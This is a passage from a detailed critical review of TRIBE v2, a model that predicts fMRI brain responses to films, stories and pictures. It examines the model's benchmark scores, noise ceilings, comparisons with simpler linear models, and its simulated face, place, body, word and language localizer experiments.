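The competition that the first version won, among 263 teams, was Algonauts 2025. Entrants received recordings of four people watching *Friends* and several films, and had to predict the same people's responses to films whose recordings the organizers had kept back. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, report a mean correlation of 0.2146 for their entry and 0.2096 for the runner-up. The lead is small, and some of it may be due to the way they combined models, because the entry was a weighted average of the predictions of 1,000 separately trained networks. (A table in the later paper credits the win to TRIBE v2, but the scores are those of the first version.)

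The scores for individual films are more useful for judging how the model might handle laboratory stimuli. The first version scored 0.32 on an unseen season of *Friends*, 0.26 on *Pulp Fiction*, 0.19 on a wildlife documentary and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. Accuracy fell as the stimulus became less like the training data, though never to near zero. A laboratory stimulus, such as a face shown for one second on a blank screen, is even less like the training data than these films.

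All four people had watched two of the films twice, and d'Ascoli and colleagues used the agreement between the two viewings to estimate the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy recordings. The first TRIBE came close to this maximum in auditory and language areas and reached 54 percent of it on average. This average corresponds to nearer 30 percent of the explainable variance, because variance depends on the square of the correlation, although d'Ascoli and colleagues give the share as 54 percent.

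d'Ascoli and colleagues compared TRIBE v2 with a linear baseline that uses the same frozen embeddings but replaces the transformer with a fixed weighting over nine seconds. TRIBE v2 outperformed the baseline on all four training datasets, on films and stories held out from training. They attribute the gain to the transformer, which seems right, since removing the transformer from the first version cut its score from 0.31 to 0.23. But the transformer has access to 100 seconds of the stimulus and the baseline only nine, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from nonlinear processing and how much from using more of the stimulus.

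The largest gains came when d'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the model to individuals in the test datasets. They trained the whole model for a single pass on half of each person's recordings, at most an hour. Its predictions for the other half were two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. This is good evidence that pretraining helps when a laboratory has only an hour of data per person. It is weaker evidence for the architecture, because TRIBE v2 had already been trained on 452 hours of other people's recordings and the linear model had not. d'Ascoli and colleagues mention that the linear model also improves when trained on many people, but they do not report results for one with the same pretraining and the same individual data.

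Accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of training data, with no sign of a plateau. Each doubling of the hours of data added roughly the same amount of accuracy, so going from 30 to 60 hours per person would help about as much as going from 15 to 30. This result comes from adding more hours of film data from the same four Courtois NeuroMod participants, so it doesn't show whether adding people or new kinds of experiment would bring a similar improvement.

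### How a prediction can beat a real scan

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on new people by running it in unseen-subject mode on the four test datasets. They compared its predictions with the average response of everyone who had watched or heard the same thing, then compared each person's own recording with that average. In every dataset, the prediction was closer to the average than most individual recordings were. In the Human Connectome Project data, which have the least noise, the model's correlation with the average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant.

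It may seem odd that a computer model should represent human brains better than a human brain does. The explanation is that a single scan is extremely noisy. Suppose that at some vertex the response everyone shares has a variance of 1, and that everything else in one person's recording has a variance of 24. "Everything else" covers scanner noise and head movement, but also any genuine response peculiar to that person. The correlation between the recording and the shared response is then

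*r* = 1 / √(1 + 24) = 0.2

which is about what the median participant achieved. The prediction contains no scanner noise and no heartbeat, so it can reach 0.4 while getting most of the response wrong. The square of 0.4 is 0.16, so it accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the shared response. The other 84 percent is variation that the people had in common and the model missed.

Averaging changes the comparison quickly. If the researchers average *N* people, the unwanted variance falls to 24/*N*, and the correlation becomes 1 / √(1 + 24/*N*):

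| Source | Correlation with the shared response | Share of its variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person's scan | 0.20 | 4% |
| Average of 4 people | 0.38 | 14% |
| Model's prediction | 0.40 | 16% |
| Average of 5 people | 0.42 | 17% |
| Average of 20 people | 0.67 | 45% |
| Average of 100 people | 0.90 | 81% |

With these numbers, the prediction is worth a little more than four people in the scanner and less than five. That is impressive for a model that had never received data from any of them, but a typical group study scans more people than that. The errors also behave differently. More participants will bring the average of real scans as close to the shared response as anyone likes, whereas running the model again gives the same prediction with the same errors. (The real yardstick was the measured average of up to 176 people, not the true shared response. At this noise level the two would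 correlate at about 0.94, so the correction is small.)

The same arithmetic explains why one model's scores can differ so much between tests. A prediction that correlates at 0.4 with the shared response would correlate at only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with one person's recording, because that recording contains far more noise. Readers therefore need to know whether a correlation for TRIBE v2 refers to individuals or to a group, and how large the group was.

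These figures are also averages over the cortex, and they apply to responses over the course of a film. Signals are much less noisy in some regions than in others, and a localizer reduces noise by repeating each condition many times. The calculation shows why beating a single scan is easier than it sounds, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a simulated contrast map.

### When a simpler model does as well

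Zhao and colleagues asked in November 2026 how much of the complexity of models like TRIBE v2 improves their predictions. They trained TRIBE v2's published architecture from scratch, rather than testing Meta's trained model, and compared it with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. Both received the same frozen embeddings from the same three networks. The recordings came from 154 people in the Human Connectome Project, ten in BoldMoments and four in the Algonauts data. In each dataset, the models had to predict the brain responses of people whose recordings they had not trained on.

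The comparison also included MIRAGE, a network by Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf that adjusts how much it draws on each layer of a single multimodal AI model. Zhao and colleagues gave it the common embeddings instead. On the Human Connectome Project films, its accuracy was within about 1 percent of ridge regression's, although it has about 1.1 billion trainable weights to ridge regression's 11 million. On the other two datasets, MIRAGE was clearly more accurate. Nonlinear models can therefore predict better than linear ones from the stimulus alone, but how much better depends on the data.

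The linear model did this well even though it used embeddings from a single moment, about three to five seconds before the scan it was predicting, while the nonlinear models could combine information from a minute or more. This longer span could explain some of MIRAGE's advantage on the other datasets and some of TRIBE v2's advantage over its own baseline.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the predicted signals in different regions rose and fell together in the same pattern as the recorded ones. The TRIBE v2 architecture did slightly worse than ridge regression on the Human Connectome Project data (a similarity of 0.56 against 0.59) and slightly better on the Algonauts data (0.63 against 0.60). On BoldMoments it did much worse, at 0.18 against 0.44. A model with more than 150 million weights may not train well on data from eight people watching very short clips, and Meta trained its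 version on much more varied data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the larger model is better at everything.

However, when the models also received the person's last eight brain scans, a linear model generally beat the nonlinear ones that had the same information. If it got fresh scans at least every four time steps, it also beat every model that relied on the stimulus alone. The slow blood response helps explain this, because the signal changes little from one second to the next. Zhao and colleagues confirmed with simulated brain activity that a slower blood response keeps such forecasts accurate for longer. An in silico experiment can't use this approach because it has no participant and therefore no recent scans.

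The study reveals less about how well models predict responses to new stimuli, because the people in the training and test groups watched mostly the same clips. The overlap was complete in two of the three datasets and about 90 percent in the third. A model could do fairly well by identifying the moment in the film and reproducing how other people had responded to it. This may be why thumbnails of 16 by 16 pixels worked as well as they did. On the Human Connectome Project films, replacing the thumbnails with V-JEPA 2 embeddings improved the TRIBE v2 architecture's accuracy by only 13 percent. d'Ascoli and colleagues used a harder test in this respect, with films and stories from datasets that played no part in TRIBE v2's training.

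Zhao and colleagues' regional results probably apply more widely. The more alike people's responses were in a parcel, the more accurately the models predicted it. On the Human Connectome Project data, ranking the 1,000 parcels by similarity between people gave almost the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of ridge regression (rank correlation 0.99). Predictions were good in visual and auditory areas and worse in the frontal and parietal areas whose responses vary more from person to person. This pattern is almost inevitable for a model that gives everyone the same prediction. It also suggests that localizers for faces, places and speech are among the more favourable experiments to simulate in this way, because they target regions found in nearly the same spot in nearly everyone.

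## Finding the regions for faces, places, bodies and written words

d'Ascoli and colleagues began their simulated experiments with the visual localizers from IBC. They gave TRIBE v2 the pictures that IBC participants had seen in the scanner and looked for the regions that preferred each kind. The expected region stood out every time: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. The model's training had included no localizers and no recordings from IBC.

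### The experiment step by step

The pictures come from two Individual Brain Charting (IBC) tasks, FaceBody and Visu. According to the project's guide, *All tasks*, FaceBody has 1,440 pictures, 144 in each of ten subcategories. These include faces, places, bodies and written characters, as well as cars and musical instruments. Visu includes faces, houses, natural scenes, animals, tools and strings of letters, with scrambled pictures as a baseline.

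TRIBE v2 takes video as input, so d'Ascoli and colleagues turned each picture into a still video. They presented the pictures in random order, each for one second, with a new one starting every eight seconds. They ran the model in unseen-subject mode to predict an average person's response. The predicted activity rose in the ventral visual stream, the pathway along the underside of the brain that includes the face and place areas, and peaked five seconds after a picture appeared.

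The predicted response peaks when a real one would, but the match is weak evidence because TRIBE v2's training already builds in the five-second delay.

To make a contrast map, d'Ascoli and colleagues took the predicted response at the peak and did one subtraction at every vertex:

contrast for faces = (average response to faces at 5 s) − (average response to the other categories at 5 s)

Five seconds after a picture appears, the response to the previous picture is thirteen seconds old and may not have faded completely. Because the order is random, what remains of it is about the same for every category, so the subtraction removes it.

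The people in the scanner did a rather different experiment:

| | IBC participants (FaceBody) | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Blocks of 12 pictures from one subcategory, 0.5 seconds each | Single pictures, 1 second each, one every 8 seconds |
| Task | Press a button when a picture reappears mirrored | None |
| Duration | About 30 minutes | 3.2 hours, if each picture appears once |
| Result | Average over the participants | One prediction for an average person |

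The slow schedule would be impractical in a scanner because few people would lie still for three hours to look at 1,440 pictures. In a simulation, it takes only computing time and produces a separate response to each picture. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain why they changed the timing, but the original timing would have suited the model poorly. V-JEPA 2 receives 16 frames per second, so a Visu picture, which participants saw for 0.2 seconds, would fill only about three frames.

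Some disagreement between the maps could come from the differences in design, even if the model were perfect. A block of twelve faces produces a larger response than a single face, but the brain also tends to respond less to each new picture in a run of similar ones. Looking for a mirrored picture also affects participants' attention in a way that the model can't simulate.

### How demanding the four results are

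These regions are favourable test cases for a model of the average brain. Kosakowski (2022) counts the responses of the face, place and body areas among the most robust functional landmarks in the human brain, and reports responses selective for all three categories in infants two to nine months old. If the model couldn't find these regions, there would be little point in testing it on anything subtler.

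The body result is probably harder to get than the face result. In films, bodies nearly always appear with faces, so a model could easily learn to treat them as one thing. FaceBody's pictures of bodies leave out the face, so to recover the body area from them, the model must have learned something about bodies themselves, or at least about the shapes of limbs and torsos.

The result for written characters is weaker than it sounds because FaceBody compares words and numbers with photographs, not with an invented alphabet. A response to any string of small shapes might produce the same map. A still video also has no soundtrack to transcribe, so the language model gets no input and TRIBE v2 receives the words only as visual patterns. The simulation can therefore show that TRIBE v2 associates the look of print with the right part of the cortex, but it provides no evidence about reading.

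### What the correlation over parcels measures

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the match between the predicted and measured maps as qualitative and back it up with the correlation between predicted and measured z-scores across the 360 parcels. Their text calls the correlation significant but gives no value for any of the four contrasts, and leaves the numbers to a figure.

Even a precise value would need some care, because a single number over the whole cortex can hide what happened in the region of interest. Suppose that in the measured map for faces, the face area in each hemisphere stands five standard deviations above the average parcel. The total variation in the map is 360 units (one per parcel, after standardizing), and these two parcels supply 2 × 5² = 50 of them. Now consider two flawed simulations:

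| Simulated map | Correlation with the measured map |
|---|---|
| Correct everywhere except the face area, which shows no preference | √(310/360) = 0.93 |
| Correct in the face area and flat everywhere else | √(50/360) = 0.37 |

The first simulation gets an excellent correlation even though it fails to find the face-selective region, which is the purpose of a face localizer. The second finds the region perfectly but gets only a mediocre correlation. The numbers are invented, but they show why the correlation has to be read together with the values for individual parcels. d'Ascoli and colleagues make this easier by marking the relevant parcels in colour in their plots.

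The score measures broad spatial agreement. It is higher when a simulation gets the preferences across the whole cortex in roughly the right order, including in regions that respond less to faces than to other things, but it doesn't measure how large those preferences are.

Averaging over a parcel also doesn't measure exact borders. If a predicted face patch were at the wrong end of the right parcel, the average would be the same. In most hemispheres, the fusiform face area consists of two separate patches, and averaging over a parcel can merge them. Parcels also differ greatly in size but count equally. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) lists 523 vertices for V1, the first visual area, and only 38 for MT, a small area that responds to motion.

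Both maps represent an average brain, so they don't show differences between people. A researcher can't use a high correlation between them to locate the face area in a particular volunteer, which is the usual reason for running a localizer.

The word "significant" is also less informative than it may seem, because the threshold depends on how many independent points the maps contain. Neighbouring parcels tend to respond alike, so the 360 points aren't independent. If they were, a correlation of 0.10 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. If they carried only as much information as 40 independent points, the correlation would have to reach 0.31. In their statistical methods, d'Ascoli and colleagues cover accuracy on films and stories but don't explain how they tested the correlation between maps.

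A spin test deals with this problem. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) used one to compare TRIBE v2's predictions with known maps of the senses. The test inflates the cortex to a sphere, rotates one map to many random positions and recomputes the correlation each time. The rotated maps are as smooth as the original but no longer line up with the anatomy. If few of them correlate as well as the unrotated map, the agreement is unlikely to come from smoothness alone.

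It would also help to know the highest correlation a model could reach. The measured FaceBody maps average data from at most nine people, so they still contain noise and individual differences, and even a perfect model would score below 1. Correlating the average map of four participants with that of the other five would give an estimate of the limit. A model score of 0.6 would be very good if the two groups correlated at 0.65, but disappointing if they correlated at 0.9.

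### What films can teach about still pictures

It isn't obvious that a model trained on films should be able to find these regions from still photographs. The films and video clips in its training data move, and the BoldMoments clips were deliberately chosen to favor movement over static scenes. A photograph that appears suddenly, stays on screen for a second and vanishes is unlike almost anything in an episode of *Friends*.

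TRIBE v2's video processing makes the problem worse. Each embedding covers the previous four seconds, or 64 frames, so a picture shown for one second fills at most 16 of them. The rest presumably show a blank screen, though d'Ascoli and colleagues don't specify what comes between pictures. Because they average the embedding over all patches, the frames before and after the picture weaken its effect on the result.

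The subtraction removes much of this problem because any odd response to still pictures in general cancels out, but errors that depend on the category remain. For example, a printed word leaves most of the screen empty while a corridor fills it, and the model might respond to that difference instead of to the words.

TRIBE v2 could have learned a preference for faces from films, without anyone labeling the faces. An episode cuts many times between close-ups of actors and shots of the outside of buildings. In a viewer's brain, the signal in the fusiform face area rises a few seconds after each close-up and falls after each shot of a building. V-JEPA 2's embeddings also change at each cut. To reduce its error, TRIBE v2 has to use features that rise and fall with the signal at those vertices, and features that reflect the presence of a face are good candidates. If a photograph of a face produces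 some of the same features as a moving face, the model will predict a response to the photograph as well.

But close-ups of faces in films also usually come with speech, often have blurred backgrounds, and are more likely than shots of buildings to be indoors. A model could predict the face area's response to films fairly well from any of these cues. The localizer separates some of them from faces, since its pictures are silent and shown without the rest of the film. It is therefore a better test of what the model has learned than another episode of the same series.

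### Pictures made to drive the face and place areas

Bladon and Bent tested the face and place areas differently, by working backwards from the predicted response to the picture. They started with a random pattern and calculated how small changes to it would affect the model's prediction. They then adjusted the pattern to increase

(average predicted response in the chosen region) − (average predicted response in the rest of the cortex)

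and repeated this 3,000 times, with a small penalty to discourage extreme patterns. The second term keeps the method from settling on a picture that excites the whole visual system. V-JEPA 2 and TRIBE v2 stayed frozen throughout, so only the picture changed. Earlier researchers had often used an image generator for this sort of search, but a generator trained on photographs may supply a face by itself. Bladon and Bent did without one.

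For the face area, all five random starts produced pictures with parts of a face, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw. In the published figure, one of the five is replaced with the clearest face the method ever produced, so the row looks slightly better than a fair sample. The best picture had a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area and −0.147 in the place area. This is good evidence that the model links face-like shapes to the right part of the cortex, because nothing else in the procedure favoured faces.

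The result for the place area was less convincing. All five starts produced parallel straight lines that did not look like scenes or buildings, and Bladon and Bent don't read more into them. The lines may matter for the simulated localizer, since FaceBody's places are corridors and houses, which are full of straight edges. A model that responded to straight edges but not to the layout of a space might still produce the right map. It would be useful to repeat Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher's comparison of an empty room with its furniture on a blank background on TRIBE v2, because furniture also has straight edges but doesn't show the layout of a space.

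Bladon and Bent also recorded the model's response to ordinary pictures of a face. The values are averages over the face area, in standard deviations of the signal:

| Picture | Predicted response in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Best picture made by the method | 0.339 |

The order is sensible, but with only one drawing and one photograph it could be partly luck. The table includes no photograph of a house or a car, so it doesn't establish a preference for faces over other photographs. The predicted response to the distorted picture is four times that to the real face, so a high predicted response doesn't guarantee a good face. Among Bladon and Bent's own pictures, too, the one with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. When they allowed colour, the method added fine-grained texture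 that raised the predicted response without making the face clearer.

They call still pictures mildly unlike the model's training data, even though they filled all 64 frames with the same picture. The one-second pictures in the simulated localizer are probably even less like the training data.

### Details that matter for repeating the work

d'Ascoli and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the localizer simulation, which is a problem for anyone trying to repeat it. In the methods, they describe the subtraction at five seconds. In the caption of the results figure, they state that they fitted a general linear model to the whole predicted time series and obtained z-scores from it. The outline of the code that Meta released lists files for training, prediction, region analysis and plotting, but no localizer script that would show which procedure they used.

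The two methods can give different maps. Suppose that faces raise the predicted response by 0.4 at one vertex, with a standard error of 0.1, and by 0.2 at another, with a standard error of 0.02. The subtraction ranks the first vertex higher. A general linear model divides each difference by its standard error, which gives z-scores of 4 and 10, and ranks the second vertex higher. A correlation over parcels does not depend on the overall scale of a map, but this division does affect it, because the standard error varies from place to place.

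In a scanner, the standard error reflects noise that would differ from one run of the experiment to the next. TRIBE v2 is deterministic, as Strawa points out, so the same video always gives the same prediction. Any variation in its predictions that a general linear model leaves unexplained must come from differences between pictures, from the surrounding pictures, or from a poor match between the predicted response and the standard shape of the blood response. A simulated z-score of 10 therefore can't be compared with a measured z-score of 10, and adding more pictures would raise the simulated score.

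Timing can also cause errors. Meta's released software shifts its predictions back by five seconds to compensate for the hemodynamic delay, so the peak should appear close to when the picture does. Reading the value five seconds after the picture, as the published method does, therefore gives the response at ten seconds, well past the peak and after the next picture has appeared. A general linear model has the same problem, because it normally adds the delay itself. It is safest to plot the average response first and find the peak. Strawa had to adjust the timing for sounds, because the predicted responses came two or three seconds later than the built-in shift allows for.

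According to the Brain Encoding Response Generator's documentation, users should not match each predicted second with a single second of the stimulus. With one picture every eight seconds, the model's 100-second window contains twelve or thirteen pictures, so repeating the run in a different random order could give slightly different values for the same picture. Running several orders and averaging the results would show how much the order matters.

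The baseline for Visu is also unclear. For FaceBody, Individual Brain Charting (IBC) lists a contrast between faces and all other categories, which corresponds to the simulated subtraction, but for Visu it lists only contrasts with scrambled pictures. Subtracting the response to scrambled pictures also leaves the response to whatever faces share with other recognizable things, so the map would cover much more of the visual cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they followed IBC's protocol but don't specify which comparison they used for the Visu pictures.

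Finally, their list names nine regions, four for the visual experiments and five for language, but gives only eight labels from the Glasser atlas. The five language regions fit the last five labels in order, which leaves FFC, V4t and PH for the face, body, place and word areas. FFC is the fusiform face complex, and V4t, on the side of the brain, presumably stands for the body area. PH could stand for either the place area or the word area. If it is the place area, the choice is odd, because despite its name PH is not one of the atlas's parahippocampal areas. Those are PHA1, PHA2 and PHA3, which Bladon and Bent combined for their own test. If PH is the word area, the place area has no label. The overall correlation is unaffected because it uses all 360 parcels, but a reader can't be sure which parcel's z-score supports the claim that the model found the place area.

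## Finding the language regions

d'Ascoli and colleagues followed the picture experiments with five language contrasts, again using tasks from Individual Brain Charting (IBC) and again in unseen-subject mode. The simulated maps picked out regions that decades of language research would lead one to expect. But the IBC participants and the model received the same stimuli in only one of the five experiments, so these results are harder to interpret than those for faces and places.

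| Contrast | What IBC participants did | What TRIBE v2 received | What stood out in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech minus no speech, in a film | Watched a short film in French | Clips from *Friends* and other films, in English | Area A5, then the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech minus natural sounds | Listened to short recordings | Recordings from the same task | The same three regions |
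| Emotional minus physical pain | Read short stories in French | English translations, as synthetic speech and timed words | Temporo-parietal junction, middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences minus word lists | Read French words one at a time | As above | Temporo-parietal junction, with a shift to the left hemisphere |
| Complex minus simple sentences | Read French words one at a time | As above | Broca's area, with a shift to the left hemisphere |

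Area A5 is part of auditory cortex, on the upper side of the temporal lobe, just outside the areas that sound reaches first. The superior temporal sulcus is the groove below it, and the middle temporal gyrus is the fold below that. Researchers have long associated Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, with grammar and producing speech. The temporo-parietal junction lies further back and responds strongly when people think about what someone else believes or feels. Researchers disagree about its borders. d'Ascoli and colleagues represent it with PGi, a parcel in the angular gyrus.

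They call the agreement with the measured maps striking but, as with the pictures, give no correlation in the text for any of the five contrasts.

### Speech in films and among other sounds

The film experiment is the weakest of the five. In the original task, called Bang, IBC participants watched about eight minutes of Alfred Hitchcock's *Bang! You're Dead*, and the contrast was between moments with and without speech. d'Ascoli and colleagues could not download the film, so they used segments of the Algonauts films and *Friends* episodes instead.

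The change of film may not matter much for such a broad contrast. The overlap with the training data is more serious, because the Algonauts recordings are part of the largest dataset used to train TRIBE v2. D'Ascoli and colleagues held some films and episodes out of training, but they don't state whether the speech segments came from those. If they didn't, the model had already been fitted to people's brain responses to the same scenes, and its map largely summarizes those recordings. Even with held-out scenes, this would be another test on ordinary television, so it wouldn't show that the model can generalize to a controlled experiment.

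The measured map also has limits. Pinho and colleagues list a single scan of about eight minutes for Bang, in a release that covers eleven people, so noise could lower the agreement even if the model were perfect. In most films, scenes with dialogue also show more faces than scenes without it. This difference affects both maps, so they could agree partly because of the faces on screen.

The comparison of speech with natural sounds is much cleaner because it involved no reading or translation. Participants listened to short recordings, and the model received recordings in random order, with eight seconds between them. The only uncertainty is which task supplied the recordings, because d'Ascoli and colleagues name Audio in the methods but ARCHI Social in the figure caption. In ARCHI Social, Pinho and colleagues had participants listen passively to human voices and natural sounds. If d'Ascoli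 and colleagues used that task, neither the participants nor the model had to do anything beyond processing the sounds.

A5 stood out most in both contrasts, while the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area stood out less. This order suggests that the contrasts reflect hearing speech as much as understanding it. Even speech in an unfamiliar language sounds quite different from rain or a barking dog, so a region could respond more strongly to speech than to natural sounds without processing words or grammar.

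The model may also have produced these results just by detecting whether a clip came with words. TRIBE v2 normally receives a transcript along with the sound, so a clip of speech comes with word embeddings and a clip of rain comes with none. A network that had learned only that these regions respond whenever there are words would produce roughly the right map. Running the same clips without the transcript would show whether the model can separate speech from other sounds by their acoustics.

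### From French print to English speech

For the other three contrasts, IBC participants read French text on a screen. TRIBE v2 treats text as something heard, so d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the sentences into English, then used a text-to-speech program to produce audio for the model and a speech recognizer to produce timed words.

An invented sentence shows how much this can change: "Le médecin que la voisine appelle arrive toujours en retard." In the reading task, its ten words would appear one at a time for 0.4 seconds each, or four seconds in all. A natural English translation, "The doctor the neighbour calls always arrives late," has eight words and takes about three seconds to say. It also drops *que*, which marks the start of the relative clause in French. The synthetic voice adds rhythm and intonation, which the reader had to supply. If the recognizer then mistakes one word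 for another, the language model receives the wrong word.

The predicted response to a short sentence begins in primary auditory cortex after three seconds and then spreads to the rest of the language network. This is the right order for someone listening to the sentence, which had been changed from print to speech. The IBC participants were reading, so their responses would have begun in visual cortex.

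Subtraction removes much of this mismatch, since the simulation uses speech in both conditions and the scanner experiment used print in both. It can't remove a difference between the conditions that exists only in the spoken version. Timing is the most likely example. The scanner experiment showed sentences and word lists at exactly the same pace, but a synthetic voice may well read a list more slowly, with pauses and a different intonation. The model could then predict different responses in auditory cortex for a reason that was absent from the scanner experiment.

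It may be simpler to give TRIBE v2 the words at their original pace and leave out the audio, since modality dropout prepared the model to predict from words alone. This shouldn't reduce accuracy much in the regions of interest. When d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained the model on one kind of input at a time, words gave the best predictions in language areas and large parts of the prefrontal cortex, while sound did best near auditory cortex. Comparing the maps with and without audio would also show how much the synthetic voice contributes.

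### Emotional and physical pain

In the Emotional Pain task, participants read short stories about people in emotional or physical pain. Both kinds of story describe suffering, so the subtraction should mostly leave what is particular to emotional pain, such as working out what a person believed, wanted or feared. d'Ascoli and colleagues present the contrast as a way to isolate regions that process emotion, but Pinho and colleagues list the task in a battery for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. The temporo-parietal junction is therefore the expected region, and it appeared in the simulated result along with the middle temporal gyrus.

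The IBC team had translated the battery's English stories into French for its participants, and d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the French back into English. Using the original English stories would have avoided one source of error.

A larger problem is that the two sets of stories use different words. A story about a broken engagement contains words for relationships and intentions, while one about a broken leg contains words for bodies and accidents. A language model's embeddings separate such topics easily. TRIBE v2's training included many hours of people telling stories about their own lives, full of words for what somebody felt or wanted. The model could have learned that such words go with activity near the temporo-parietal junction, which would be enough to recover the region. Real brains might also respond partly to the vocabulary. The contrast can't separate a response to social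 words from a response to reasoning about minds, in people or in the model.

IBC includes a better-matched experiment on the same question, ARCHI Social. It includes stories about a character's false belief and stories about mechanical cause and effect, and participants listened to some of each. Simulating the spoken stories would allow a comparison in which both the participants and the model receive speech.

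### Sentences, word lists and grammar

The last two contrasts come from the IBC reading task. Sentences minus word lists isolates the combining of words, and complex minus simple sentences should show where the brain responds to more difficult grammar. In the simulation, the predicted response was higher for sentences than for word lists in areas associated with meaning, such as the temporo-parietal junction, and higher for complex than for simple sentences in areas associated with grammar, such as Broca's area.

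These are the most interesting of the language results. Both conditions contain words, so the model can't succeed just by detecting them. It was trained on natural speech and not on word-list experiments. There was good reason to expect it to have trouble with word lists, because an encoding model that Tuckute and colleagues had fitted to sentences made wrong predictions for rewritten sentences that resembled them. The two contrasts also emphasize different regions, which counts in TRIBE v2's favour. A model that predicted more activity across the whole language network whenever the text became richer or harder would have produced much the same map for both.

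Both maps also shifted towards the left hemisphere, as they should, since language depends mainly on the left side in most people. A simple subtraction could produce such a shift for an uninteresting reason. Suppose that the model always predicts half as large a response on the right as on the left (the numbers are invented):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Word lists | 0.6 | 0.3 |
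| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The difference is larger on the left, although the two sides distinguish sentences from lists equally well. But d'Ascoli and colleagues mapped z-scores, and halving the whole signal at a vertex also halves the standard error, so both sides would get the same z-score. The shift they report therefore can't come only from weaker predictions on the right. They don't give the size of the shift. The usual measure, a laterality index of (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*), where *L* and *R* are the responses on the two sides, would have allowed a direct comparison with the participants.

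Translation is most likely to affect the contrast between complex and simple sentences. The IBC team controlled the complexity of the French wording, but English often lets a speaker leave out a relative pronoun, as in the example about the doctor, and a translator may replace an awkward construction with a simpler one. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't describe checking whether the English sentences still differed in grammar, or whether translation had introduced differences in length or word frequency. Any of these differences could make Broca's area stand out.

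Unlike the model, the participants also had to answer a probe question after each sequence. Ten unrelated words are harder to remember than a sentence, so the measured difference between sentences and lists includes a difference in effort.

The five do not include Fedorenko's standard localizer, which subtracts the response to pronounceable non-words from the response to sentences. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* reports that more than 600 people have done this standard version. IBC's reading task includes lists of pseudowords, so the real data for a similar comparison exist, but the stimuli are hard to prepare for TRIBE v2. A pseudoword has no translation, and a speech recognizer is liable to replace it with the nearest real word, which would turn the control condition into an ordinary word list.

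MOUS, a Dutch dataset, might allow a fairer test of both sentence contrasts. According to *Implications of Stimulation Modality and Control Condition on BOLD Response*, MOUS compares sentences with their scrambled versions, so both conditions contain the same words. Its complex sentences have a relative clause, while its simple ones have only a main clause. Some participants read the material and others listened to it, so researchers could compare the simulation with real listeners and then check how much the map changes for readers.

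### Whether translation matters

Using English sentences to predict the responses of French readers makes sense only if the two languages produce similar responses. On 23 November 2026, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* that partly supports this assumption. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) reports that the team used embeddings from multilingual language models to predict brain responses in speakers of 21 languages. The main result, as Samuel Nastase explains in his review of the preprint (*Open reviews*, 2025), is that an encoding model fitted to brain responses in one language also predicted responses to another, without further training, when given embeddings of the second language.

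The study had only two or three participants per language, so it is better evidence about what languages have in common than about any particular pair. It also tested something slightly different from d'Ascoli and colleagues' simulation, because De Varda and colleagues gave their model the language that the participants had processed, while TRIBE v2 received a translation. If anything, their result is a reason to try the simulation with the original French. Llama 3.2, which supplies TRIBE v2's word embeddings, can process French, although the speech in TRIBE v2's training data was in English. Running the model on both versions would be an easy way to measure the effect of translation.

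Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*. Native speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story, each in their own language. The researchers fitted encoding models to one group and used them to predict the responses of the others. The models transferred in high-level language regions and in the default-mode network, which includes parts of the angular gyrus. This is encouraging for the contrasts that depend on meaning. TRIBE v2's test data include the audiobook *Le Petit Prince* in the same three languages, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy for each language.

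The Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) describes a study in which English-Chinese bilinguals read stories in both languages in a scanner. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in each, but the language systematically altered the finer detail. Averaging over a whole parcel would probably hide these fine differences, so translation is unlikely to explain much of the result for emotional pain or for sentences versus word lists.

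The evidence is less helpful for comparing complex and simple sentences, because Zada and colleagues and the Gallant Lab studied shared meaning, and a translation can keep a sentence's meaning while changing its grammar. The cross-language results also don't show how much it matters that the participants read while the model received speech.

### The general linear model

For the language maps, d'Ascoli and colleagues fitted a general linear model to the predicted responses, but they describe it in an unusual way. Ordinarily, the analyst derives the expected time courses (the regressors) from the stimulus times and uses them to explain the recorded signal. In a simulation, TRIBE v2's prediction should replace that signal.

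d'Ascoli and colleagues write instead that they obtained the regressors by convolving the predicted BOLD responses with the standard blood response, which means smearing them out over time. Taken literally, this puts the prediction among the regressors, where the stimulus times belong, and applies the blood response twice. A predicted response that already peaks after five seconds would peak after about ten, and it's unclear what signal the regressors would then explain.

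This is probably a wording error. The researchers used a standard tool, FirstLevelModel from the nilearn package, with its default settings. Given a signal and a table of stimulus times, the tool builds the regressors itself, which would produce the ordinary analysis. The files that Meta lists include no script for these contrasts, so the code can't confirm this. Publishing the script, the translated sentences and their word timings would resolve the question and let other researchers check whether the complex sentences were still complex in English.

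## Outside tests: visual position, pitch, motion and charts

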